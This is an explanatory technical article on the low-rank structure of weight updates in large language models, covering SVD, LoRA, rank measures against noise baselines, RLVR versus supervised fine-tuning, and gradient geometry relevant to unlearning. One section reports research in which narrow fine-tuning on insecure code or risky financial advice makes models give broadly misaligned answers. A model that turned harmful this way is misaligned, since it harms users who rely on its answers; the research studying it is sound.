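# Low-rank structure of weight updates in large language models, and why dominant singular subspaces are easy to edit and easy to corrupt

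## Weight matrices, singular values and three meanings of "dominant direction"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost everything it has learned is stored in its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Further training, for example to follow instructions or to forget how to make a pathogen, changes these matrices. The weight update (ΔW) is a matrix's value after this training minus its value before. Researchers often find that a few directions account for much of an update's size, which they call low-rank structure.

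Low-rank structure makes further training more efficient, since one can train and store a few directions instead of a full matrix. It may also make it hard to change one thing in a model without affecting the rest. If many tasks use the same few directions, editing them can damage unrelated abilities, and later training can undo the edit. How far this concern is justified depends on the meaning of "dominant" directions, a term the literature uses in three different ways.

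### What a weight matrix does to an activation

At each layer the model holds a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, for every token. This is the token's activation vector, x. A linear layer multiplies x by its weight matrix W and passes on the product, y = Wx. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the multiplication easier to see by splitting W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

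Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, its singular value. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the singular values run from largest to smallest. The layer's output is the sum of the terms σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀx), where each term is uᵢ multiplied by σᵢ and by the amount of x that lies along vᵢ.

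Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, describe these vectors as the model's "latent skills". Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning, treat them only as a structural proxy and warn against taking them for a literal partition of knowledge. The interpretation in *GCPO* is safer, because every matrix has an SVD, even one full of random numbers.

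A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the arithmetic:

```
[3  0]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 1.5  -1.5]
[4  5]  =  [4.5  4.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]
```

The first piece on the right has singular value √45, about 6.7, with input direction (1, 1)/√2 and output direction (1, 3)/√10. The second has singular value √5, about 2.2, with input direction (1, −1)/√2 and output direction (3, −1)/√10. The input x = (1, 1) produces the output (3, 9) entirely through the first piece, and x = (1, −1) produces (3, −1) entirely through the second.

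The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so W here has rank two and each piece has rank one. The energy of a piece is its singular value squared. The energies add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, here 45 + 5 = 50, so the first direction has 90% of the energy. Truncating W to rank one means keeping the first piece and dropping the second, which leaves a squared error of 5, the energy of the dropped piece. No other rank-one matrix comes closer to W, by a theorem usually credited to Eckart and Young. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the others.

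The update ΔW is a matrix of the same shape as W, so it has an SVD too. People who call an update low-rank usually mean that a few directions hold most of its energy, and rarely that most of its singular values are exactly zero. There are several measures of this concentration, such as the stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

### Comparing subspaces

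Researchers often study a group of directions, say the top 50, and the subspace they span, which is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of them. Two directions, for example, span a plane. Two subspaces can be close in some directions and far apart in others, so comparing them requires a set of angles, called principal angles, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) defines them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

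One SVD gives the principal angles between two subspaces. If the columns of a matrix X are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of Y do the same for the second, then the singular values of XᵀY are the cosines of the principal angles. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises from it at 30° are planes that share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 30°, with cosines 1 and 0.87. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to measure how far training rotates the leading directions of a weight matrix.

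A related quantity is the share of an update's energy that overlaps a given subspace, which needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. Yang and colleagues count energy that overlaps the top k input directions of W, the top k output directions, or both. By their formula, if the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, an update with no preferred direction would put about 0.4% of its energy there when k is 8 and 23% when k is 512. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake the 23% for evidence that the update favors those directions.

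### The kinds of training that produce an update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good replies, raising the probability that the model assigns to each token of those replies. Developers use it to add knowledge or change a model's style.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, so it needs no written replies. An automatic check scores each attempt, for example by testing whether the final number matches or whether the code passes its tests, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Many versions also penalize drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

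Either kind of training can change every entry of W, which is called full fine-tuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the update up to a fixed scaling factor: ΔW = BA. For an m by n matrix, this means training mr + rn numbers instead of mn (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the rank of the update cannot exceed 16, regardless of the training data.

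Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or tendencies from a trained model. It uses a forget set, which is the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is data on which the model's behaviour should not change. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training update to lower the probability of the text in the forget set.

Relearning tests whether unlearning has removed content from a model or only stopped it from appearing in the model's answers. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the forget set into parts of 80% and 20% that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both parts, fine-tune the model on the larger one and then question it about the smaller one. If the model recovers answers that the fine-tuning didn't supply, the knowledge was still in the weights.

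### Three kinds of dominant direction

The leading directions of the weights are the singular vectors of the original W with the largest singular values. One can compute them from the model without any data. Zhu et al. and Yang et al. use "principal" to refer to these directions.

The leading directions of the update ΔW are its singular vectors with the largest singular values. They exist only after some training, and another training run may produce different ones.

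The high-variance directions come from the activations, here the vectors that enter a layer. To find them, one runs text through the model, collects these vectors and computes their principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most, next most, and so on. Different text gives different axes. Xiao and colleagues call the first few axes the dominant components and the rest the minor components. Papers differ in how they treat the average vector, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first. Xiao and colleagues subtract it and then add it back as an extra component at the head of the list, while Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, skip the subtraction.

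The input directions of W and the principal components of its input activations are easy to confuse because they are vectors in the same space. The small matrix above has leading input direction (1, 1)/√2. If the activations entering it have mean zero, with variance 1 along that direction and 100 along (1, −1)/√2, their highest-variance direction is perpendicular to the leading direction of W. Each piece of W produces an output variance equal to its energy times the input variance along its direction, which is 45 × 1 = 45 for the first piece and 5 × 100 = 500 for the second. Truncating W to rank one therefore keeps 90% of its energy but discards 92% of its output variance.

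*Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that when engineers compress a model, a matrix close to W need not give outputs close to WX, where the columns of X are activations. A known remedy is to decompose WS instead of W, where S is a matrix that captures the spread of the activations (SSᵀ = XXᵀ). The singular values of WS then give the exact output error from dropping their directions. In the example, with X scaled by the number of tokens, these values are 6.7 for the old leading direction and 22.4 for the other one, so the order flips.

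The two kinds of direction would coincide if the principal components of the activations were the input directions of W in the same order, for instance if the activations had a variance of 100 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). In trained models they coincide only partly. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the input directions of weight matrices with the principal components of the activations in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. It scores each input direction by its best match with any component. In one BERT matrix, where the vectors have 768 entries, scores rose above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and were lower in between. The matrices that write out the result of the attention step showed almost no match, and no matrix showed a match before training. The score ignores the variance of the matching component, so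 a high value shows that W has adapted to some axis of the data, but not that the strongest direction of W is the one along which the data vary most.

The two sets of directions also differ in how concentrated they are. *Lillama* (2024), a paper on compression, reports that the activations of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, are closer to low-rank than their weights. But activations can still need many dimensions. Fang and colleagues examined the vectors that enter the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-3B while it worked through mathematics problems. These vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and capturing 99% of their energy took about 1,350 dimensions on average across the layers listed.

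Weight updates are more directly tied to activations. In plain gradient descent, each training token adds a rank-one matrix to ΔW, the outer product of the activation at that token and an error signal from the layer's output (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026, *RepSelect*). The input directions of an update are therefore mixtures of training activations, but the strongest directions in the update need not be the strongest in the activations. When Sondej and colleagues summed these products over a forget set, the top 50 directions of the sum had a 65% overlap with the top 50 principal components of the activations. The algebra does not tie ΔW to the original W. Training may strengthen a direction that W already has, or it may add a strong one nearly orthogonal to all the existing ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call an intruder dimension.

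### The argument for editing elsewhere

Researchers on unlearning have drawn a practical conclusion from low-rank structure. Sondej and Yang gave an early form of it in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), where they remove the average and the top principal components from activations and error signals before computing the unlearning update. *RepSelect* has the fullest statement. In general form the argument runs:

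1. Weight updates concentrate in a few directions.
2. These few are the dominant directions.
3. Different tasks share them.
4. Changes made there therefore disturb other abilities.
5. Later training readily rewrites whatever an edit put there.

So precise and lasting edits belong in other directions.

Simple algebra supports this conclusion, and Fang and colleagues use it to protect reasoning skills during later fine-tuning. Let the rows of a matrix H be the activations that a layer receives when the model reasons. If every input direction of ΔW is orthogonal to all of these rows, then HΔWᵀ = 0, and the update does not change the layer's outputs on those activations. "Elsewhere" here means orthogonal to the activations of the behaviour one wants to keep.

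Sondej and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues also refer to activations, specifically those of the forget set, so their version of premise 2 concerns high-variance directions. Zhu and colleagues refer to the leading directions of W, and report that SFT changes them while RLVR mostly avoids them. Yang and colleagues use the same meaning when they argue for premise 4, based on their finding that accuracy falls when they push more of an update into the leading directions of W. This result applies to high-variance directions only to the extent that they coincide with the leading directions of W, and in the two-by-two example the two are at right angles.

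## How low-rank a weight update is

Premise 1, that weight updates concentrate in a few directions, combines two claims that need separate evidence. The functional claim is that a model can learn a task through an update confined to a few directions. The spectral claim is that when training can change every weight, much of the energy of the resulting update ΔW is in a few directions. Both claims are about the directions of ΔW, not of W or the activations.

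Many different updates produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer from a rank-one update that works what unrestricted training would have done. Nor can we assume that the direction with the most energy in an unrestricted update is the one that produces the behaviour.

### Training with few directions

Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) showed that fine-tuning works even when restricted to a small random subspace of a model's parameters. The smallest number of dimensions that suffices is the task's intrinsic dimension. Hu and colleagues built LoRA on a related hypothesis, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes as a low "intrinsic rank" of the updates themselves. Low intrinsic dimension makes this hypothesis plausible but doesn't prove it, because intrinsic dimension counts adjustable numbers, whereas rank counts independent directions in a matrix. For example, a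 fixed random matrix multiplied by one adjustable number has dimension one but full rank.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes how Hu and colleagues judged how large the rank had to be. They trained adapters from two random seeds and compared the leading input directions of the factor A. Directions that appear in both runs probably come from the task, and the others may be noise. The test covers only LoRA's own factors, so it doesn't show what full fine-tuning does.

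In reinforcement learning, the rank can be as low as one. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) compares ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs, on both the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the harder ones in MATH.

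Schulman and colleagues had expected this after estimating how much information training provides. In supervised training, every token of the answer provides information, whereas in RLVR an attempt of thousands of tokens receives a single score. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt, training provided at most 320,000 bits. Rank-one adapters on all of the model's matrices have about 3 million parameters, so one direction per matrix has enough room. An unrestricted update could still have high rank, because training could spread those bits over every available direction.

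Supervised training needs a higher rank. In the same experiments, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, but low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much larger shortfall on multi-step procedures such as handling an insurance claim. After training on 2,700 conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 4.47 for task success with full fine-tuning and 2.10 with a rank-128 adapter, as judged by another language model. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 narrowed the average gap on insurance only from 2.17 to 1.93, so either the procedures need a far higher rank, as the title suggests, or something other than rank held LoRA back. The learning rate is one possible cause, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

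A rank-one update can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a single rank-one adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions rose sharply. The model seemed to recover after training on about 40 examples of good advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

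It's less clear how the effect depends on rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% under full fine-tuning. They suggest that a single direction has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so training draws on a misaligned persona the model already has. But they used only one seed per rank, and the 7B and 14B models showed no such peak at rank 1. The rank-64 adapters also learned the training data better, so rank was not the only thing that varied. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a vision-language model, with a misalignment score of 39 at rank 8 and 71 at rank 256.

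### Cutting an RLVR update down to one direction

LoRA limits the rank of an update before training, whereas Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced it afterwards. For models trained with full-parameter reinforcement learning, they computed the SVD of each ΔW, kept only the largest component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up to match the norm of the full update, and added it to the base model. Across 13 models and ten training algorithms, the resulting models had on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. The same method failed on models trained by SFT or distillation (training on another model's outputs), which needed many more components.

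The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it slightly overstates how much of the gain from training the method recovers. If a base model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, a score of 79.2% counts as 99%, although it represents 96% of the gain. The result is still striking for one direction per matrix.

The enlargement matters more for what "low-rank" means. Let p₁ be the strongest direction's share of the update's energy. Matching the update's norm requires multiplying that piece by 1/√p₁, which is 5 if p₁ is 4%. The squared distance between the enlarged piece and the real update is then 2(1 − √p₁) times the update's energy, or 1.6 times in this example. The squared distance between the base model and the trained model equals the update's energy. So whenever p₁ is below 25%, the rank-one model is further from the trained model than the base model is, yet it solves problems about as well as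 the trained model.

RLVR updates seem to be of this kind. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) plotted the updates' singular values in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* and found one large value followed by a long tail that holds almost all the energy. They write that the first piece would be too small to have an effect without the enlargement. The strong first direction of RLVR therefore supports the functional claim well but the spectral one only weakly.

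Rank one is also enough only for the ability that the training rewarded. Ye and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, kept only the first direction of each weight update, and enlarged it. The model's instruction-following score fell from 53.4 to 46.7 and its safety score from 86.6 to 82.2. Most of the models they tested had similar losses. They conclude that the discarded directions maintain a model's other abilities, but enlarging the first direction could also have caused the losses.

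Reinforcement learning and SFT also differ in how they change LoRA adapters. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked rank-16 adapters in eight models. Under reinforcement learning, the adapters' energy became concentrated in fewer directions at every learning rate they tried, while under SFT at moderate learning rates it began to spread out after about 25 steps.

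Cai and colleagues go further and call approximate low rank "completely absent" in SFT. But they compared SFT with reinforcement learning, not with a random matrix, and SFT updates, too, are more concentrated than a random matrix.

### Five measures of rank

An update from full fine-tuning almost always has full rank, so researchers measure its approximate rank instead. Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy, and qᵢ is the singular value σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.

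The following example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose an update is a 100 by 100 matrix with one singular value of 10, nine of 4, thirty of 2 and sixty of 0.5. The four groups have energies of 100, 144, 120 and 15, for a total of 379. The last column of the table gives approximate values, calculated from the theory of large random matrices, for a matrix of the same shape filled with random numbers.

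| Measure | Definition | Invented update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 | 99 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 68 | 81 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 35 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 11 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 3.8 | 25 |

The stable rank is 379/100, or 3.79. The 90% energy rank is 35, because 90% of the total energy is 341, the ten strongest directions supply 244, and each of the next 25 adds 4. The threshold count is 100 because even the weakest singular value, 0.5, is above 1% of the largest, 10. With a cutoff of 10%, the count drops to 40, compared with about 87 for the random matrix. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one cutoff over the other.

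All five numbers are correct, but they give different weight to the strongest directions. At one extreme, the threshold count treats a direction of strength 0.5 like one of strength 10. At the other, the stable rank depends only on the top direction's share. Someone could therefore cite the 100 to call this update diffuse or the 3.8 to call it low-rank.

Different measures can also share a name. Liu and colleagues compute their "effective rank" from the energy shares pᵢ instead of the qᵢ, which gives 27 instead of 68 for the invented update.

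As a noise baseline, an m by n matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum when the matrix is square. The baseline is higher for long, thin matrices, up to about half the maximum for the shapes found in small language models. A stable rank of 30% of the maximum therefore suggests structure in a thin matrix but not in a square one.

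### Fine-tuning updates compared with noise

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applied all five measures to the same set of updates. The updates came from fully fine-tuning two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text with about the same number of tokens each: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. The shuffled articles keep the vocabulary and word frequencies but leave almost nothing else to learn.

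A further pair of runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. It started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. In the control run, Altaf swapped the better and worse replies in a random half of the pairs, so that the data contained no preference on balance. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. These are the results for Qwen, averaged over 168 matrices, with ranks as fractions of the maximum:

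| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction SFT | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
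| DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO, half swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Original weights W | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The instruction update's rank is 2% below that of noise by threshold count, but 4.5 times lower by stable rank. This difference explains an apparent conflict in earlier work. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that full fine-tuning updates need ranks 10 to 100 times those of a typical LoRA adapter to hold 90% of their energy, and Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that updates from reinforcement learning and preference training have 99.2–99.8% of full rank. Both groups counted directions, and a count doesn't show that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Altaf made the same mistake at first and took the 97% to mean that fine-tuning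 looks almost like noise.

The top direction holds 4.2% of the update's energy. That is nearly seven times the share expected from noise, so the concentration is real, but about 96% of the energy lies in other directions.

Trained matrices in general have a lower stable rank than noise, so falling below the noise baseline does not set the updates apart. Qwen's original weights, for example, have a stable rank of 0.178, well below the baseline. The updates' stable rank is usually lower still, by about half on Qwen and by three quarters or more on SmolLM2. The exception is in Qwen's down projections, the matrices that write out the result of each feed-forward block, where the instruction update and the weights have about the same stable rank.

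The controls are evidence against reading the shape of an update as a trace of what the model learned. Instruction data gave nearly the same values as Wikipedia and code on Qwen, and values between those two on SmolLM2. The DPO model ranked the better reply higher in 65% of held-out pairs and its control did so in 51%, which is chance level, yet their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update, with 9% of its energy in one direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Altaf has no explanation for this. He ruled out the obvious candidate, a general push towards frequent words, because the instruction and code updates also contain one. A strong leading direction is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a compact skill. The content of the training data affects which directions an update uses more than it affects the shape.

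### Released models and the rounding problem

These models were small and had little training, so Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models, up to Qwen3-8B in size, each pair being a model before and after a stage of further training. The threshold counts were again close to those for noise, at 91–99% of the maximum, but the stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. For Qwen3-8B, the value was 0.082, compared with 0.373 for noise.

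The most extreme values in this set are the least reliable. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Many weights lie near 0.02, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change smaller than half that gap. Changes that survive carry rounding errors, which add many weak directions to ΔW.

Altaf estimated the largest singular value that rounding alone could produce and counted the directions above it. In most pairs, more than 90% of the directions exceeded this estimate. In OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model, only 13% did in the DPO stage and 3% in the reinforcement-learning stage, and 39% and 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero. The high threshold counts for these stages may therefore be mostly rounding, and their very low stable ranks, 0.012 and 0.013, reflect a few real directions above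 the rounding error. Altaf draws no conclusion from these results about preference training or reinforcement learning. Updates from reinforcement learning are typically far smaller than those from SFT (by one to two orders of magnitude in the comparison by Cai and colleagues), so this problem will often arise in the models whose rank is most interesting.

Storing weights in bf16 can spoil experiments as well as measurements. In Altaf's first round of training, which kept the weights in bf16 throughout, 77–98% of them never changed.

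The released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was trained from a checkpoint on a side branch, not from the main released base model. The weights of the SFT model and the main base model have a cosine similarity of 0.00, so the two don't share an initialisation. Yet the difference between them has a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true update. A researcher who subtracted the wrong base would therefore get a plausible figure with no sign of the error.

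### What the rank of W leaves out

Some studies measure W before and after training instead of ΔW. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the entropy effective rank of weight matrices in seven pairs of base and post-trained models and found it almost identical within each pair. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. They took this as support for the view that post-training is superficial, meaning it mostly selects among things the base model can already do.

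But a measure of W is unlikely to detect an ordinary update. Adding ΔW to W changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, and updates are small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that, across eight model configurations, post-training changed every weight tensor but moved the weights by less than 13% of their norm.

Altaf used Qwen3-0.6B to test whether a nearly unchanged effective rank implies that post-training is superficial. The real post-training update changes the effective rank of W by 0.13%. Altaf replaced the update in each matrix with random numbers scaled to the same norm, which changed the effective rank by 0.5%. The base model solves 59.5% of the GSM8K problems, but with the random update it solved only 4.1% in one draw and 4.8% in another. Some of the damaged models' answers ran into the length limit, but only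 7–8% of those that finished were right. Since a model can lose most of its accuracy while its effective rank barely changes, effective rank can't settle whether post-training is superficial or deep.

In another version of the test, Altaf kept the singular values of the real ΔW, which turns the base model into a working assistant, and replaced only its directions with random ones. Accuracy fell to 5.8%. All five measures give the randomized matrix the same value as the real update because the two have the same singular values. An update's effect depends on its directions, which no measure of rank captures.

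### The disputed Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Post-training tends to raise the chance that a model's first answer is right, but for large k it can lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. To recover some of the lost variety, their method, Timber, moves the model partway back towards its base. It computes the effective rank of ΔW, leaves that many leading directions unchanged and shrinks the rest, for example to a fifth of their strength. They report average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points over five benchmarks on seven models. The largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.74% to 28.79%.

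The effective rank of an update is close to its value for noise, so the cutoff is high. On Qwen3-0.6B, the edit leaves 83% of the directions unchanged, which hold 98.9% of the energy, and alters only the directions holding the other 1.1%. Altaf compared this edit on GSM8K with two larger ones. The first halves everything beyond a cutoff set by the stable rank. The second shrinks the whole update evenly to the size it has after the first, which is about three quarters of the original on average.

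| Edit of the Qwen3-0.6B update | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Timber, tail × 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Stable-rank cutoff, tail × 0.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 | +2.7 |

Neither Timber setting had an effect distinguishable from zero, and shrinking the whole update worked best. On this benchmark, the gain came from making the update smaller, and choosing directions by their singular values added nothing.

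On GPQA-Diamond, Timber again changed accuracy by less than a point, with a margin of error of about three points either way. That excludes a gain as large as the one Wu and colleagues report, but not a small one. But here shrinking the whole update appeared to lower accuracy by 3.1 points, while pass@4 rose by 7.5 points. So uniform shrinking does not improve results in general, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' warning that simple scaling often fails.

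The dispute remains open because Altaf tested only one small model, without extended reasoning, and limited answers to a quarter of the length allowed in the Timber paper. A rerun that doubled this limit still showed no gain from Timber. Those who think the cutoff matters now seem to bear the burden of proof, since an edit to 1% of an update's energy would need an unusual mechanism to add five points.

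### What "low-rank" can mean

Whether an update is functionally low-rank depends on the task and the kind of training. One direction per matrix is enough for RLVR on mathematics and for spreading misalignment in some models, but not for large supervised datasets. The same holds for truncating an update after training. Altaf removed everything beyond the stable-rank cutoff from the Qwen3-0.6B update, which was 59% of its energy, and pass@1 on the first 300 GSM8K problems fell by 4.2 points. Altaf also cites Ping and colleagues (2024), who found that compressing updates by plain truncation to a low rank hurts performance.

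Full fine-tuning produces weight updates (ΔW) that are spectrally high-rank, but their leading singular directions hold several times the energy expected by chance. In SFT, most of the energy still lies outside those directions. Premise 1 is therefore true of full fine-tuning in a weaker form than the phrase "low-rank update" suggests, while LoRA updates are low-rank by construction. A fair description of an update's rank gives the measure used, that measure's value for noise, and the share of energy in the leading directions.

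Under the weaker form, an edit that avoids an update's few strongest directions avoids the largest individual changes from fine-tuning, but most of the total change from later training will still fall in the other directions.

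## Why gradient training concentrates change in a few directions

Fine-tuning updates put several times more energy into their leading directions than random matrices do, even when training can change every weight. Part of the reason is that gradient descent builds each change to a layer from the activations that enter it, and those activations vary far more along some directions than others. Under simple assumptions, the weights therefore change fastest along the high-variance directions. This argument concerns the dominant directions of the activations, not the singular vectors of W.

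### The gradient as a sum over tokens

Let L be the training loss, the number that training tries to lower. For one token, let g be the output gradient, which lists how fast L changes as each entry of the layer's output y = Wx changes. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount ε raises yᵢ by εxⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone, so the loss changes by εgᵢxⱼ. The derivative for that weight is gᵢxⱼ, and the table of all these products is the outer product gxᵀ, a rank-one matrix. The same W acts on every token, so the full gradient is a sum:

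G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ

Plain gradient descent subtracts ηG from W at each step, where η is the learning rate. Every row of G is a weighted sum of the activations, and every column is a weighted sum of the output gradients. If a direction v is orthogonal to all the activations in the batch, then Gv = 0, so the step does not change how the layer responds to v.

*Backward Lens* (2024) also shows that the rank of G cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a ten-token sentence can change W in at most ten directions. But a training batch can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, many more than a layer has inputs, and in that case this limit does not restrict the rank. In ordinary training, concentration must come from some terms of the sum being much larger than others, or from many of them pointing in the same direction.

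### Uneven errors and uneven activations

Output gradients vary greatly in size across tokens. At the model's final output, the error signal for a token is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that came next, so a token predicted with 99% confidence contributes very little. Inside the model, the signal at a token depends less directly on how well that token was predicted, because it also includes errors from later tokens. Sondej and colleagues note that most tokens have near-zero gradients, so a matrix of much lower rank than the token count can approximate the update.

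Activation variance is also concentrated in a few directions. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, on text about hazardous biology, the top ten principal components held 19% of the variance, or about 1.9% each, while components ranked 300 to 400 held about 0.05% each. If variance were equal in every direction, ten components would hold at most a quarter of a percent in total. Xiao and colleagues describe a much stronger concentration across all layers of the same model, where the first few components hold the overwhelming majority of the variance. The degree of concentration seems to depend on the layer and on how one measures it.

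A simple case shows how this unevenness carries over to G. Suppose the output gradients are random, unrelated to the activations or to each other, and have the same average size at every token. The expected value of GᵀG is then proportional to the sum of xxᵀ over the tokens. The leading input directions of G therefore tend to be the high-variance directions of the activations, with energy proportional to their variance. The concentration can be even stronger if the output gradients depend systematically on the activations.

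This fits the 65% overlap that Sondej and colleagues measured between the top 50 directions of a summed gradient and those of the activations. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 1%, so the activations account for much, though not all, of the gradient's direction. The 65% figure describes a gradient taken at one point, not an update accumulated over training.

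The outer products also leave a visible pattern. If g = (5, 1, 1) and x = (1, 10, 1), then

```
        [5  50  5]
gxᵀ  =  [1  10  1]
        [1  10  1]
```

The large entry of g makes the whole first row stand out, and the large entry of x does the same for the second column. Sondej and colleagues found such stripes in the update for unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The weights whose change helped remove a paraphrase of that fact formed stripes, and so did the weights whose change damaged the separate fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

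In one small demonstration, the stripes made it more effective to block whole rows and columns of an update than individual weights. Sondej and colleagues used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which weights would do damage. When they blocked individual weights, the damage was still 33% as large as the intended effect, because the harmful weights shift within a stripe from one fact to the next. Blocking whole rows and columns cut the ratio to 5%, which would be expected if a shared activation or output gradient causes the damage.

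### Gradients measured in language models

The gradients of large models have a few strong directions. In *Spectra*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters at several stages of training. About 1.5% of the directions had singular values roughly 10 to 100 times larger than the rest.

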